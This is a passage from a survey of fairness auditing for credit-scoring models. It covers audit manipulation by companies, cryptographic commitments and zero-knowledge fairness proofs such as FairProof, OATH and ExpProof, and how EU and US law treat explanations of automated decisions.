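Godinot and colleagues propose keeping the audit sample secret even while the company cooperates. The company labels a large set of applications and commits to its answers. The auditor then reads a random subset using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which answers were read. Reading an answer took about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gigabyte one.

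This doesn't stop the company from labelling the whole set with a fairer model. The auditor therefore includes some applications whose real decisions are already known, called canaries. If the company has changed m of n answers and can't recognise the canaries, k of them reveal the manipulation with probability

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

When the lender changes 30 of 400 answers, the auditor detects it 79% of the time with 20 canaries and 98% of the time with 50. The auditor can get canaries from customers or by querying the public service.

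Godinot and colleagues calculate that hiding the sample often roughly doubles the chance of detection. The company has to change extra answers as a safety margin, because a random sample could show a larger gap than the full set does. However, the researchers prove only that a margin of a certain size is enough for the company to pass reliably. A smaller margin might also work, so hiding the sample might help less than they calculate. On a dataset of online posts, where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, detection remained unlikely even with 50 canaries.

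### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer truthfully during an audit and deploy a different model afterwards. If the auditor may repeat the old queries, the new model has to answer them the same way, but the company can change its decisions about everyone else.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculate how much the parity gap could then vary. If the company's type of model can fit any pattern of decisions, the range is

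2 − (share of men queried) − (share of women queried)

The gap can run from −1, when the lender approves every woman and no men, to 1, when it approves every man and no women. If the auditor queries 100 of the 500 men and 100 of the 500 women, the possible values still span a range of 1.6. The width of that range depends only on how many people in each group the auditor queries, so choosing them cleverly narrows it no more than choosing them at random.

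A company can manipulate an audit less when its model is less flexible. The researchers tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees under about 500 settings in total, with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. On Adult and a small dataset about students, the most flexible tree-based models came close to the maximum range of 2. Linear models and perceptrons allowed little manipulation on the larger datasets but more on the student data. Flexibility had less effect on COMPAS.

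On the two larger datasets, the most accurate version of each type of model was fairly easy to audit. But switching to the version hardest to audit usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Knowing the type of model therefore helps the auditor only if the company can neither choose an unusually flexible version nor store the audited answers in a separate table.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage a company can do after even the best-chosen audit. If the auditor checks B people, an unrestricted company can later increase the gap by at least

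(N − B) / (size of the larger group)

or by zero if B exceeds N. Here N is the number of people whose decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap. In plain words, the company can still reverse the decision about every such person the auditor didn't check.

For the lender, N is 400, made up of the 200 men it rejects and the 200 women it approves. If an auditor checked 100 of these people, the gap could still grow by 300/500 = 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. But the auditor doesn't know in advance whom the lender rejects. A random sample of 100 would include only about 40 of the 400, so the gap could reach 0.92.

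A sample made up only of rejected men and approved women would also badly misrepresent the lender. Verma and colleagues therefore consider an auditor whose sample must show a gap close to the true one. With 50 men and 50 women and a tolerance of 0.05, their formula gives a possible increase of 0.675. But the formula doesn't account for the direction of the gap, so the sample could show women ahead when men are actually ahead. If the sample has to show men ahead, the possible increase rises to about 0.72.

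These are worst cases, and ordinary models left much less room for manipulation in the researchers' experiments. For logistic regression on COMPAS, there was very little room once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. A lender would also lose money if it rejected creditworthy women just to widen the gap. Still, a single audit can't rule out the company changing its model later. The auditor can repeat the audit with new applications and collect decisions from new customers, or the company can provide cryptographic proof that it still uses the audited model for everyone.

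## Cryptographic proofs that tie an audit to the deployed model

A lender that keeps its model secret can swap it without the auditor or the customers noticing. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to prevent the swap while keeping the model secret. Its goal is "procedural regularity", meaning that a company or agency applies the same rule to everyone and fixes the rule before it knows whom it will judge. Certifying a system doesn't guarantee this. For example, many American jurisdictions require certified software in voting machines, but in many cases officials have used updated, uncertified versions instead.

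### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The lender takes the file that contains its model, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters:

commitment = Hash(model, random number)

The lender publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly find a second model that produces the same string, so the lender can't replace the model later and claim the replacement was the original. The string reveals nothing about the model, and the random number stops competitors from guessing a model and testing the guess. If a court orders the lender to disclose the model, the lender hands over the model and the random number, and anyone can recompute the string to check that it matches.

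A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender convince the auditor of a fact about the model without revealing the model itself. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that they have different colours. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

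Proofs about models also rely on random checks that a liar would almost certainly fail. The lender writes out its calculation as a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and a program produces a proof that every step is correct. The lender might prove this statement:

I know a model and a random number that produce the published commitment, and this model's parity gap on the auditor's records is at most 0.05.

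### One audit of the lender

With these two tools, an audit of the lender could run as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model and publishes the commitment. Any later proof about a different model will fail.
2. The auditor draws fresh applications at random and sends them to the lender. The lender can't choose a flattering sample, and it is too late to adjust the model to suit these records.
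3. The lender runs the committed model on the applications and proves that the parity gap is within the limit. It can't answer with a fairer model, because the proof would not match the commitment.
4. The lender sends each later applicant her decision with a proof that the committed model produced it from her application. It can't use another model for customers or change the model after the audit.

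Everyone has to check against the same commitment, because a lender that gave each applicant a different commitment could also use a different model for each. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or an official government journal. They also suggest that the company commit to each applicant's data and decision, so that a court could later examine a disputed case. When the lender updates its model, it has to make a new commitment and be audited again.

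### What the existing systems prove

Researchers have built systems for parts of this process. *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023) covers the training of decision trees, on the premise that an audit of a finished model can depend heavily on which test records the auditor uses. The company trains its tree with an algorithm that limits unfairness. It also commits to the tree and the training data, and proves that the tree meets the fairness limits on those data. The auditor sees neither the tree nor the data, so it must trust that the company committed to its real training data.

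Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each customer a personal certificate. It contains a number ε, which means that anyone whose permitted features lie within a distance ε of hers would get the same decision, whatever their sex or race:

distance between permitted features ≤ ε  ⇒  same decision

To find ε, the company sets the sensitive attributes to each possible value in turn, measures each time how far the customer is from the nearest point where the decision changes, and takes the smallest distance. The proof uses a slightly lower figure that is easier to verify. If the lender rejects a woman but would approve a man with the same income and payment record, ε is zero. A positive ε proves that changing her sex alone would not have changed the decision, so the proof works like a swap test in which the lender can't substitute a different model.

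A small ε is not evidence of discrimination, because an applicant just below the cutoff has a small ε even if the model ignores sex. This also weakens FairProof's main fairness test, in which the "unfair" models were just those trained with less smoothing. Those models had lower values of ε, but perhaps only because their decisions changed more abruptly. The certificates also miss proxies. The lender that approves everyone with five years of unbroken employment never uses sex, so many of its applicants could get good certificates despite a parity gap of 0.20.

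*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZkAudit, which lets a company prove that it trained a model honestly on a committed dataset. The company can then prove the result of any calculation that an auditor requests on the data and weights. The auditor learns the model's architecture but not its weights. ZkAudit does not protect against a company that has manipulated the training data.

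*OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) covers both the model's certification and its later decisions about customers. The company first proves that its model is fair on a calibration dataset. Customers then give the auditor cryptographic commitments to their applications, so the company can't alter its records of them. Later, the company proves that its decisions about these customers were fair, and the auditor checks a sample of these decisions to confirm that the certified model produced them. The published version, *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, emphasises that such certificates cover the data a company receives in use, not only a fixed test set.

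Checking a random sample of decisions takes much less work than checking them all. If the lender had altered 5% of its decisions, a sample of 90 would give the auditor a 99% chance of finding at least one altered decision, whether the lender had judged a thousand applicants or a million. However, OATH assumes that the company and its customers don't collude. A lender could raise women's recorded approval rate by inventing successful female applicants.

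*FairZK* (2025) calculates an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on individual records. For a linear score, the difference between men's and women's average scores equals the weights times the differences in their average features. Neural networks need looser limits, so a company might be unable to prove that its model is fair even when it is. The method also depends on someone supplying honest summaries of the inputs.

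*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) proves fairness for neural networks, single decision trees and models built with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the first zero-knowledge proof that a company trained an XGBoost model correctly on a committed dataset.

The table compares reported times, which are only a rough guide because the researchers used different computers and measured different tasks. Amortised times spread the time taken by one-off work over many cases.

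| System | What the company proves | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-PROFITT | Fair training on committed data | Decision trees and random forests | 0.0005 seconds, amortised |
| FairProof | Individual fairness for one customer | Networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 8 units each | 1.17 minutes and 43.5 KB per customer on German Credit |
| OATH | Group fairness from calibration to live decisions | Any classifier that produces a score | 0.23 seconds while the customer waits; 9.7 seconds per decision, amortised, for 42.5 million parameters |
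| FairZK | A limit on unfairness, without individual records | Logistic regression and neural networks | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |
| AudiFair | Fairness on a dataset | Decision trees, XGBoost and neural networks | 42 seconds to prove and 2 to verify, for 100 trees and 10,000 records |

Most lenders' scoring models would fit within these limits, but large language models would not. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as too demanding to be practical. Proving each customer's prediction separately can also be slow. Franzese and colleagues estimate about nine minutes per query for a large image network, even with a highly optimised system that doesn't check fairness. Proving training is harder still, because training takes far more computation, often involves chance, and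 makes each step depend on the last, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains.

### Proving that an explanation is correct

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same tools to LIME. Before any customer applies, the company commits to its model and fixes LIME's settings. Each customer then receives a decision, an explanation, and a proof that both come from the committed model. This prevents the company from making the decision with one model and explaining another, as in Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer example, and from choosing convenient settings for each customer.

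LIME also involves chance, and a company could rerun it until it got an explanation it liked. ExpProof prevents this by having both sides contribute to the random seed:

1. The company commits to a secret random number.
2. The customer sends her own random number with her application.
3. The company adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the key to a hash function, which generates the altered copies of her application.
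4. The company proves that it generated the copies this way.

Neither side can steer the result, since the company fixes its number before it sees the customer's, and the customer never sees the company's.

The company must then prove the model's output for each altered copy and show that it fitted the linear model correctly. Because repeating the whole fitting procedure inside a proof would be slow, the company supplies its solution together with a second set of numbers from which anyone can calculate a lower bound on the error of every possible solution. This error includes LIME's penalty for complexity. If the company's solution has an error of 0.412 and the bound is 0.411, no other linear model can have an error more than 0.001 lower. The verification program only needs to check that the difference is small.

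Yadav and colleagues tested four versions of standard LIME. Each version drew altered copies of the input from either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution, and either gave nearby copies more weight or weighted them all equally. All four produced about equally faithful explanations. The researchers recommend Gaussian sampling with equal weights because it produced faithful explanations with little computation.

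They also tested BorderLIME, a variant for applicants far from the decision boundary. If the lender's model rejects every altered copy of an application, LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME takes small steps from the application in several random directions until the decision changes, then runs LIME around the closest point it found. Its explanations were at least as faithful as standard LIME's.

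The networks in the experiments had two hidden layers of 16 units each, or roughly 500 to 700 parameters in total, and the random forests had five or six trees. The figures in the table are averages per explanation for the recommended version, measured on a server with 64 processors.

| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
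| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

At 1.17 minutes each, explanations for the lender's 1,000 applicants would take about 20 hours. That is practical, and customers can verify their proofs almost instantly. But the researchers kept the time down by using only 300 altered copies per explanation, and the explanations were more faithful with LIME's usual 5,000. The proof software also required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

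### Certificates that hold only for the audit data

A fairness certificate can be mathematically correct and still give little evidence of how a company treats its customers. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) consider a company that knows the audit records before it commits to a model. The company can choose its training data so that the model treats the audit records fairly and everyone else unfairly. It then trains the model exactly as the rules require, so even an additional proof of honest training would not expose it.

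On three datasets, the researchers produced decision trees whose parity gap between men and women was close to 0 on the audit records and close to 1 on new records. In other experiments, a model could be more than 99% accurate in the audit and less than 30% accurate on fresh data. Two standard statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit data regularly failed to detect a problem. The attack could also work when the company knew only some of the audit records. Most of the experiments used decision trees, but early results suggest that the method extends to XGBoost and neural networks.

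The fairness result is somewhat artificial. The trees looked fair in the audit because their decisions about those records were essentially random, and an auditor who also checked accuracy would notice this. A parity gap close to 1 among real customers would also be obvious to anyone who counted the decisions those customers received. A company hiding a smaller gap could manipulate the audit less obviously.

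Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published systems and found six at least partly vulnerable, including Confidential-PROFITT. The papers describing several of the six did not specify when the company sees the audit data, but suggested using public datasets, which the company could study in advance. FairProof avoids the problem because it uses no audit dataset. OATH's first check is vulnerable if the company chooses the calibration data, but its later checks on real customers are not.

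The remedy is the order of steps in the lender's audit: the company commits first, and only then does the auditor draw fresh records. Luck and colleagues prove that this works for any property an auditor can estimate from a sample, and calculate how many records it takes. Suppose the auditor wants a model with an error rate of at most t, and passes any model whose error on the sample is at most t + δ. With n records, the chance of passing a model whose true error exceeds t + 2δ is at most

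2 × e^(−2nδ²)

For 10,000 records and δ = 0.02, that is less than one in a thousand. A parity gap compares two approval rates, so estimating it takes more data. A similar calculation gives about 19,000 applications from each group for the same margin and confidence, or about 3,000 with δ = 0.05. The auditor also needs new records for every audit, since the company may learn the old ones.

### What a valid proof leaves open

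Fresh records help only if they resemble the lender's applicants. If the auditor draws them from a census, the committed model may have a small parity gap on those records and a large one among actual applicants.

A proof also shows only that the calculation was done correctly, so the data that went into it may still be false. If the lender records a woman's income as 20,000 when she earns 30,000, it can still produce a valid proof that the committed model rejects the application on file. She can catch this if she checks the proof against her own copy of the application, as OATH's customer commitments allow. She may have no way to check information that the lender got elsewhere, such as a credit score.

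A proof also doesn't cover what people do with the model's output. A loan officer could reject a woman the model approved, or offer her a higher interest rate. If the lender must send a valid proof with every final decision, the applicant would at least see that the rejection doesn't match the model's output. If the model only advises the officer, there is no mismatch to find, so the auditor has to compare the officers' decisions across groups.

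A correct explanation can also mislead. Suppose the lender commits to a scaffolded model that rejects women but decides by application date whenever an input looks like a LIME probe. The lender uses the same model for everyone, so every proof is valid, but LIME still reports that the date matters most. ExpProof makes the model's architecture public, which might reveal a wrapper built from separate models, but the lender could try to train a single network to behave the same way. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a company from training a model to produce innocent-looking explanations, and they point to proofs of training as the solution. Such proofs could rule out a hidden penalty on the sensitive attribute, but the company might still choose misleading training data.

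LIME can even miss discrimination that nobody has tried to hide. In ExpProof's uniform version, the altered copies differ from the original by at most 0.2 in each feature. Suppose the lender codes women as 0 and men as 1, and uses a decision tree that rejects anyone whose entry for sex is below 0.5. That entry stays below 0.5 in every copy of a woman's application, so LIME's explanation shows no effect of sex, and the lender can prove that it computed this explanation correctly. The Gaussian version would push about two of the 300 copies past 0.5, which might be enough to reveal the rule. BorderLIME should detect the rule because it searches for the point where the decision changes.

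Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that proving that software of any kind meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or good policy. Someone still has to decide which fairness measure to use and how large a gap to allow.

### Trusted hardware, escrow and inspection

Trusted hardware can provide much of the same assurance with less computation. Some processors have a sealed area where a program can run without the computer's owner seeing or changing what happens. The chip then signs a statement of which program it ran, a process called remote attestation. The lender could run its model there, and the auditor and customers could check that the signed statements refer to the audited version. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes this for language models that assess grant applications, so that an applicant or appeal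 board could verify which model produced an assessment. However, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip's design could undermine the assurance.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence they can recheck later. For a fast stream of decisions, it recommends proofs for a sample of them, and trusted hardware when the parties are willing to rely on the chip.

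The lender and the auditor may need neither if they can agree on an independent agent to hold a copy of the model. The auditor would collect real decisions from customers and ask the agent to rerun them. In the tests for *Show Me You Comply*, an ordinary computer took 4.7 millionths of a second to run a logistic regression once. At that speed, the agent could recheck all 1,000 of the lender's decisions in about five milliseconds. The published commitment would confirm that the lender had deposited the model it committed to, and any mismatched decisions would show that it had used something else. The agent would have to keep the model secure, and the lender would have to deposit every update.

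An inspector who can open the model, in escrow or on the lender's premises, can look for things that nobody thought to include in a proof. A zero-knowledge proof establishes only the property the auditor chose to check, and it hides a scaffolding wrapper as effectively as a trade secret. For a single lender with a small model, inspection under a confidentiality agreement is therefore likely to reveal more than a proof and cost less. Proofs are more useful when no one will trust an inspector, or when thousands of customers each want to check their own decision.

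Commitments are worth having in either case, because they take almost no effort to produce. A lender that publishes one for each version of its model creates a record that a court can use years later. The lender could still refuse to open a commitment, or claim to have lost the file. Kroll and colleagues compare this to destroying evidence. When a party does that, American courts can presume that the missing material was unfavourable to it.

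## What explanation audits can support in law and regulation

Most rejected applicants never reach a court that could order a company to open its commitment, so they have only the reasons the company gives them. European and American law both require companies to give reasons for certain automated decisions. Those reasons are supposed to be true, but neither body of law gives applicants much help checking them.

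### The European right to an explanation

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people significantly affected by a decision that a computer makes alone are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Selbst and Powles replied to the sceptics in 2017 by arguing that the GDPR's rights together required an explanation in practice. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) expected that the EU's highest court would eventually have to settle the matter.

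In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case that began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy. It told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. A Vienna court saw "clear indications" that this information was false. It worried that any company could supply a false explanation if applicants can't verify what they are told.

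An expert advised the Vienna court that the company should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice didn't go that far. It held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow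 a law like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be true. A lender that explains a fairwashed surrogate, or the second model in Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer example, has not explained the procedure it applied. But the Vienna court had also asked whether the applicant must receive enough information to verify the explanation, and the Court of Justice answered only by describing what the company must explain. In practice, an authority or court that can see the protected material is much better able than the applicant to check the explanation.

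A true explanation can still leave out discrimination. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell applicants how much a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Goethals and colleagues describe a rejected applicant who had eight such explanations, seven of which didn't mention sex. A lender could send any of those seven without saying anything false.

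### Article 86 and the delay to the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used in education, employment and credit. People who believe that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, the article also applies when a person makes the final decision. The GDPR's rule can still apply to some of these cases, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

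The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act seems to have taken effect on time, although the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Article 86 is also absent from *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an unofficial list of 11 changes to the Act. A timeline from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, shows the Act's general provisions applying from 2 August 2026.

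A company could still dispute this by arguing that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III.

Article 86 may not help the lender's applicants, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that this excludes credit scoring from Article 86. The Consumer Credit Directive already entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of how a lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of any automated processing. This right applies whenever the assessment involves such processing, an easier condition to meet than the GDPR's.

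Article 86 contains no procedure for checking an explanation. A false explanation would hardly be the "meaningful" one the article requires, but the applicant would first have to discover that it was false. Górski notes that a separate article gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, access to source code. They could use this access to compare the explanation with the system.

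### Reasons and disparate impact in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for a decision. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, says these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. As in Europe, a false reason breaks the rule, but applicants receive only a short list of reasons and have no way to test it. If the list doesn't mention sex, they can't tell whether the lender ignored sex or concealed its use.

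Regulation B also recognised disparate impact, in which a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) removed it with a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule doesn't change the duty to give reasons. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already told Congress that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination rather than disparate impact. The regulator of national banks has also dropped disparate impact from its guidance, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

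Disparate impact claims remain available for many mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and the CFPB's new rule doesn't alter state laws. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expects the rule to affect credit cards, car loans and personal loans most. The courts may reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that this reading contradicts 50 years of consistent authority, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) considers the outcome unclear.

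The change makes explanations more useful to a company that wants to hide discrimination. Under the old test, an approval rate of 60% for men and 40% for women could start a case, whatever the lender's explanation showed. If a regulator looks only for intentional discrimination, the dispute shifts to how the model reached its decisions, and a low attribution to sex, which fairwashing can fabricate, helps the defence.

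### Whether auditors should ignore explanations

Bordt and colleagues, who distinguished cooperative from adversarial settings, argue that post hoc explanations can't serve their legal purpose in adversarial ones, such as when a bank explains a rejection to someone who may sue. They think this holds even if the bank never uses an attack like scaffolding.

Bordt and colleagues start from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Every explanation method has to make assumptions about what counts as a reason. The company can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations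 for the same person could be quite different even when their predictions matched. An auditor can reject a method that ignores the model, but usually can't prove that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another.

An auditor must query the model even to check that the company's explanation has something to do with it. An auditor who can query the model can also test its decisions for discrimination directly, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that the explanation is then redundant.

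The claim about true reasons is weaker for simple statements than for attributions. An auditor can check whether "You would have been approved with 3,000 more in income" is true by submitting the changed application. The bigger problem is that the company chose this statement from many others.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that companies making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and people can't easily tell which ones. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. When the data consist of a few meaningful features, as in many loan applications, readable models often perform about as well as black boxes.

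A readable model would make some discrimination easy to see. If the lender's formula adds 0.20 for men, anyone who reads it can see the problem, and the law students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study mostly distrusted a biased model when they saw its actual rules. But nobody can tell from the rule "approve anyone with five years of unbroken employment" that it accepts 60% of men and 40% of women. The lender would also have to prove that it uses the model it published. A readable model may also be less accurate, since the neural network in Alcarva's study predicted defaults better than the simple model. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

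Bordt and colleagues accept that developers can use explanations to find faults. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell think counterfactual explanations can help people understand, contest and change decisions. Górski thinks technical explanations serve consumers badly, but observes that an applicant who learns from one that a model discriminates by age can use this in court.

Casper and colleagues defend a third use. They want auditors to have access to a model's internals, partly so that the auditors can interpret the model themselves. Bordt and colleagues partly agree. They accept that an auditor's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, and insist only that the auditor design and run them. They also accept that an auditor with the source code and training data can rule out manipulation of the explanation, but not show that it is the uniquely correct one. The two groups therefore disagree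 mainly about explanations that the company supplies, and the attacks described in earlier sections support Bordt and colleagues on that point.

Górski proposes that companies give a justification instead: the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the decision. The proposal follows the example of judges, who have to give legal reasons but don't have to describe every thought that led to the judgment. An applicant would probably find a justification easier to dispute than a list of attributions. However, it offers little protection against discrimination, because it deliberately separates the stated reasons from the way the model reached its decision, so a company could cite a real rule to justify a discriminatory decision.

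### Outcome tests and explanations on the same lender

An outcome test compares decisions across groups or matched cases without using an explanation. To see what it finds, consider three versions of the lender, each with equal numbers of male and female applicants:

- The direct lender adds 0.20 to men's probability of approval. Men and women have similar incomes and payment records.
- The proxy lender approves everyone with five years of unbroken employment and never uses sex.
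- The masked lender also adds 0.20 for men and subtracts 0.05 for each missed payment, but its male applicants have missed four more payments on average. The two effects cancel out.

| Lender | Gap in approval rates | Effect of swapping sex on an application | SHAP attribution to sex, for a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.20 | Probability changes by 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Proxy | 0.20 | None | 0 |
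| Masked | 0 | Probability changes by 0.20 | −0.10 |

An auditor who compares approval rates and runs the swap test catches all three lenders without using any model explanations. Both tests are needed because approval rates alone don't expose the masked lender, and the swap test alone doesn't expose the proxy lender. Unmanipulated SHAP values, used alone, would correctly show that the proxy lender doesn't use sex, but they wouldn't reveal its 0.20 gap in approval rates.

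SHAP does help the auditor find the rule to question, because it attributes the proxy lender's decisions to unbroken employment. Suppose 100 of the 300 rejected women have worked for five years in total but took a break, compared with 20 of the 200 rejected men. If the lender ignored breaks, it would approve 300 women and 320 men, and the gap in approval rates would fall from 0.20 to 0.04. The auditor could then ask whether the stricter rule predicts repayment any better.

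The checks also differ in the data they need and in how a company can game them:

| Check | What the auditor needs | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | Complete decisions and each applicant's group | Leave out records, discourage women from applying, or approve them on worse terms |
| Swap test | Query access and realistic applications | Answer the auditor with a fairer model |
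| Auditor's own SHAP values | Query access and representative background data | Use scaffolding or retrain the model |
| Company's explanation | Only the explanation | Choose the surrogate, method, data or encoding |

Decisions that the auditor collects from customers are the best starting point, because manipulating an explanation can't change them. However, approval rates leave out women who never apply, and the CFPB's new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants.

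### How much access the auditor needs

Bordt and colleagues argue that query access makes the company's explanation redundant, but they don't claim that queries reveal everything an auditor needs to know. Casper and colleagues explain that queries often fall short because they show only the whole system's answers, so an auditor can't study its parts separately. An auditor with the code could find a scaffolding wrapper and test the biased model without it.

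Later work by Zaccour and colleagues on poor audit data, and by Godinot and colleagues on altered answers, strengthens the case for giving auditors more access. Cofone and Strandburg propose that strong disparities trigger further disclosure, which would let an auditor start with outcomes and demand the model only when there is reason to.

European law now supports parts of this approach. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company can't use trade secrecy to keep the relevant information from the authority or court. The Omnibus also gave companies a broader legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. That removes one obstacle to outcome tests, which require knowing which group each applicant belongs to.

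### Explanations that reassure without informing

Auditors also have to interpret what they see, and a detailed explanation can reassure people even when it is irrelevant. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate, so most of the Black men must have passed.

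The researchers showed 83 online participants eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group saw only each candidate's profile and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair.

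Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. Both groups with extra information rated the model as fairer by race, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.9, but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

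The study's participants weren't professional auditors, and they couldn't query the model. The researchers also deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender. They showed similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model failed every Black man. The study is therefore stronger evidence against letting a company design the display than against explanations that an auditor chooses.

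### Cases outside the laboratory

There is no well-documented case of a company deliberately manipulating an explanation to hide discrimination. The reports about Meta's ad library concern altered search results, not explanations. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes closer, since the Vienna court suspected that the explanation was false. But the Court of Justice did not find that the company had intended to mislead CK or discriminated against her. It left open the possibility that the company had simply failed to give her the profile it had prepared for the phone operator.

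Other well-known disputes involve missing explanations. Górski describes Dutch childcare benefit cases in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination and officials relied on the results without further insight. Wisconsin courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS software where the decision had a separate rationale.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that fairwashing is rare, because few outsiders can compare an explanation with the model behind it. The Vienna court grew suspicious because the information CK received indicated very good credit, yet CK had failed to qualify for a €10 contract. A false explanation that matched the decision would not have raised that suspicion.
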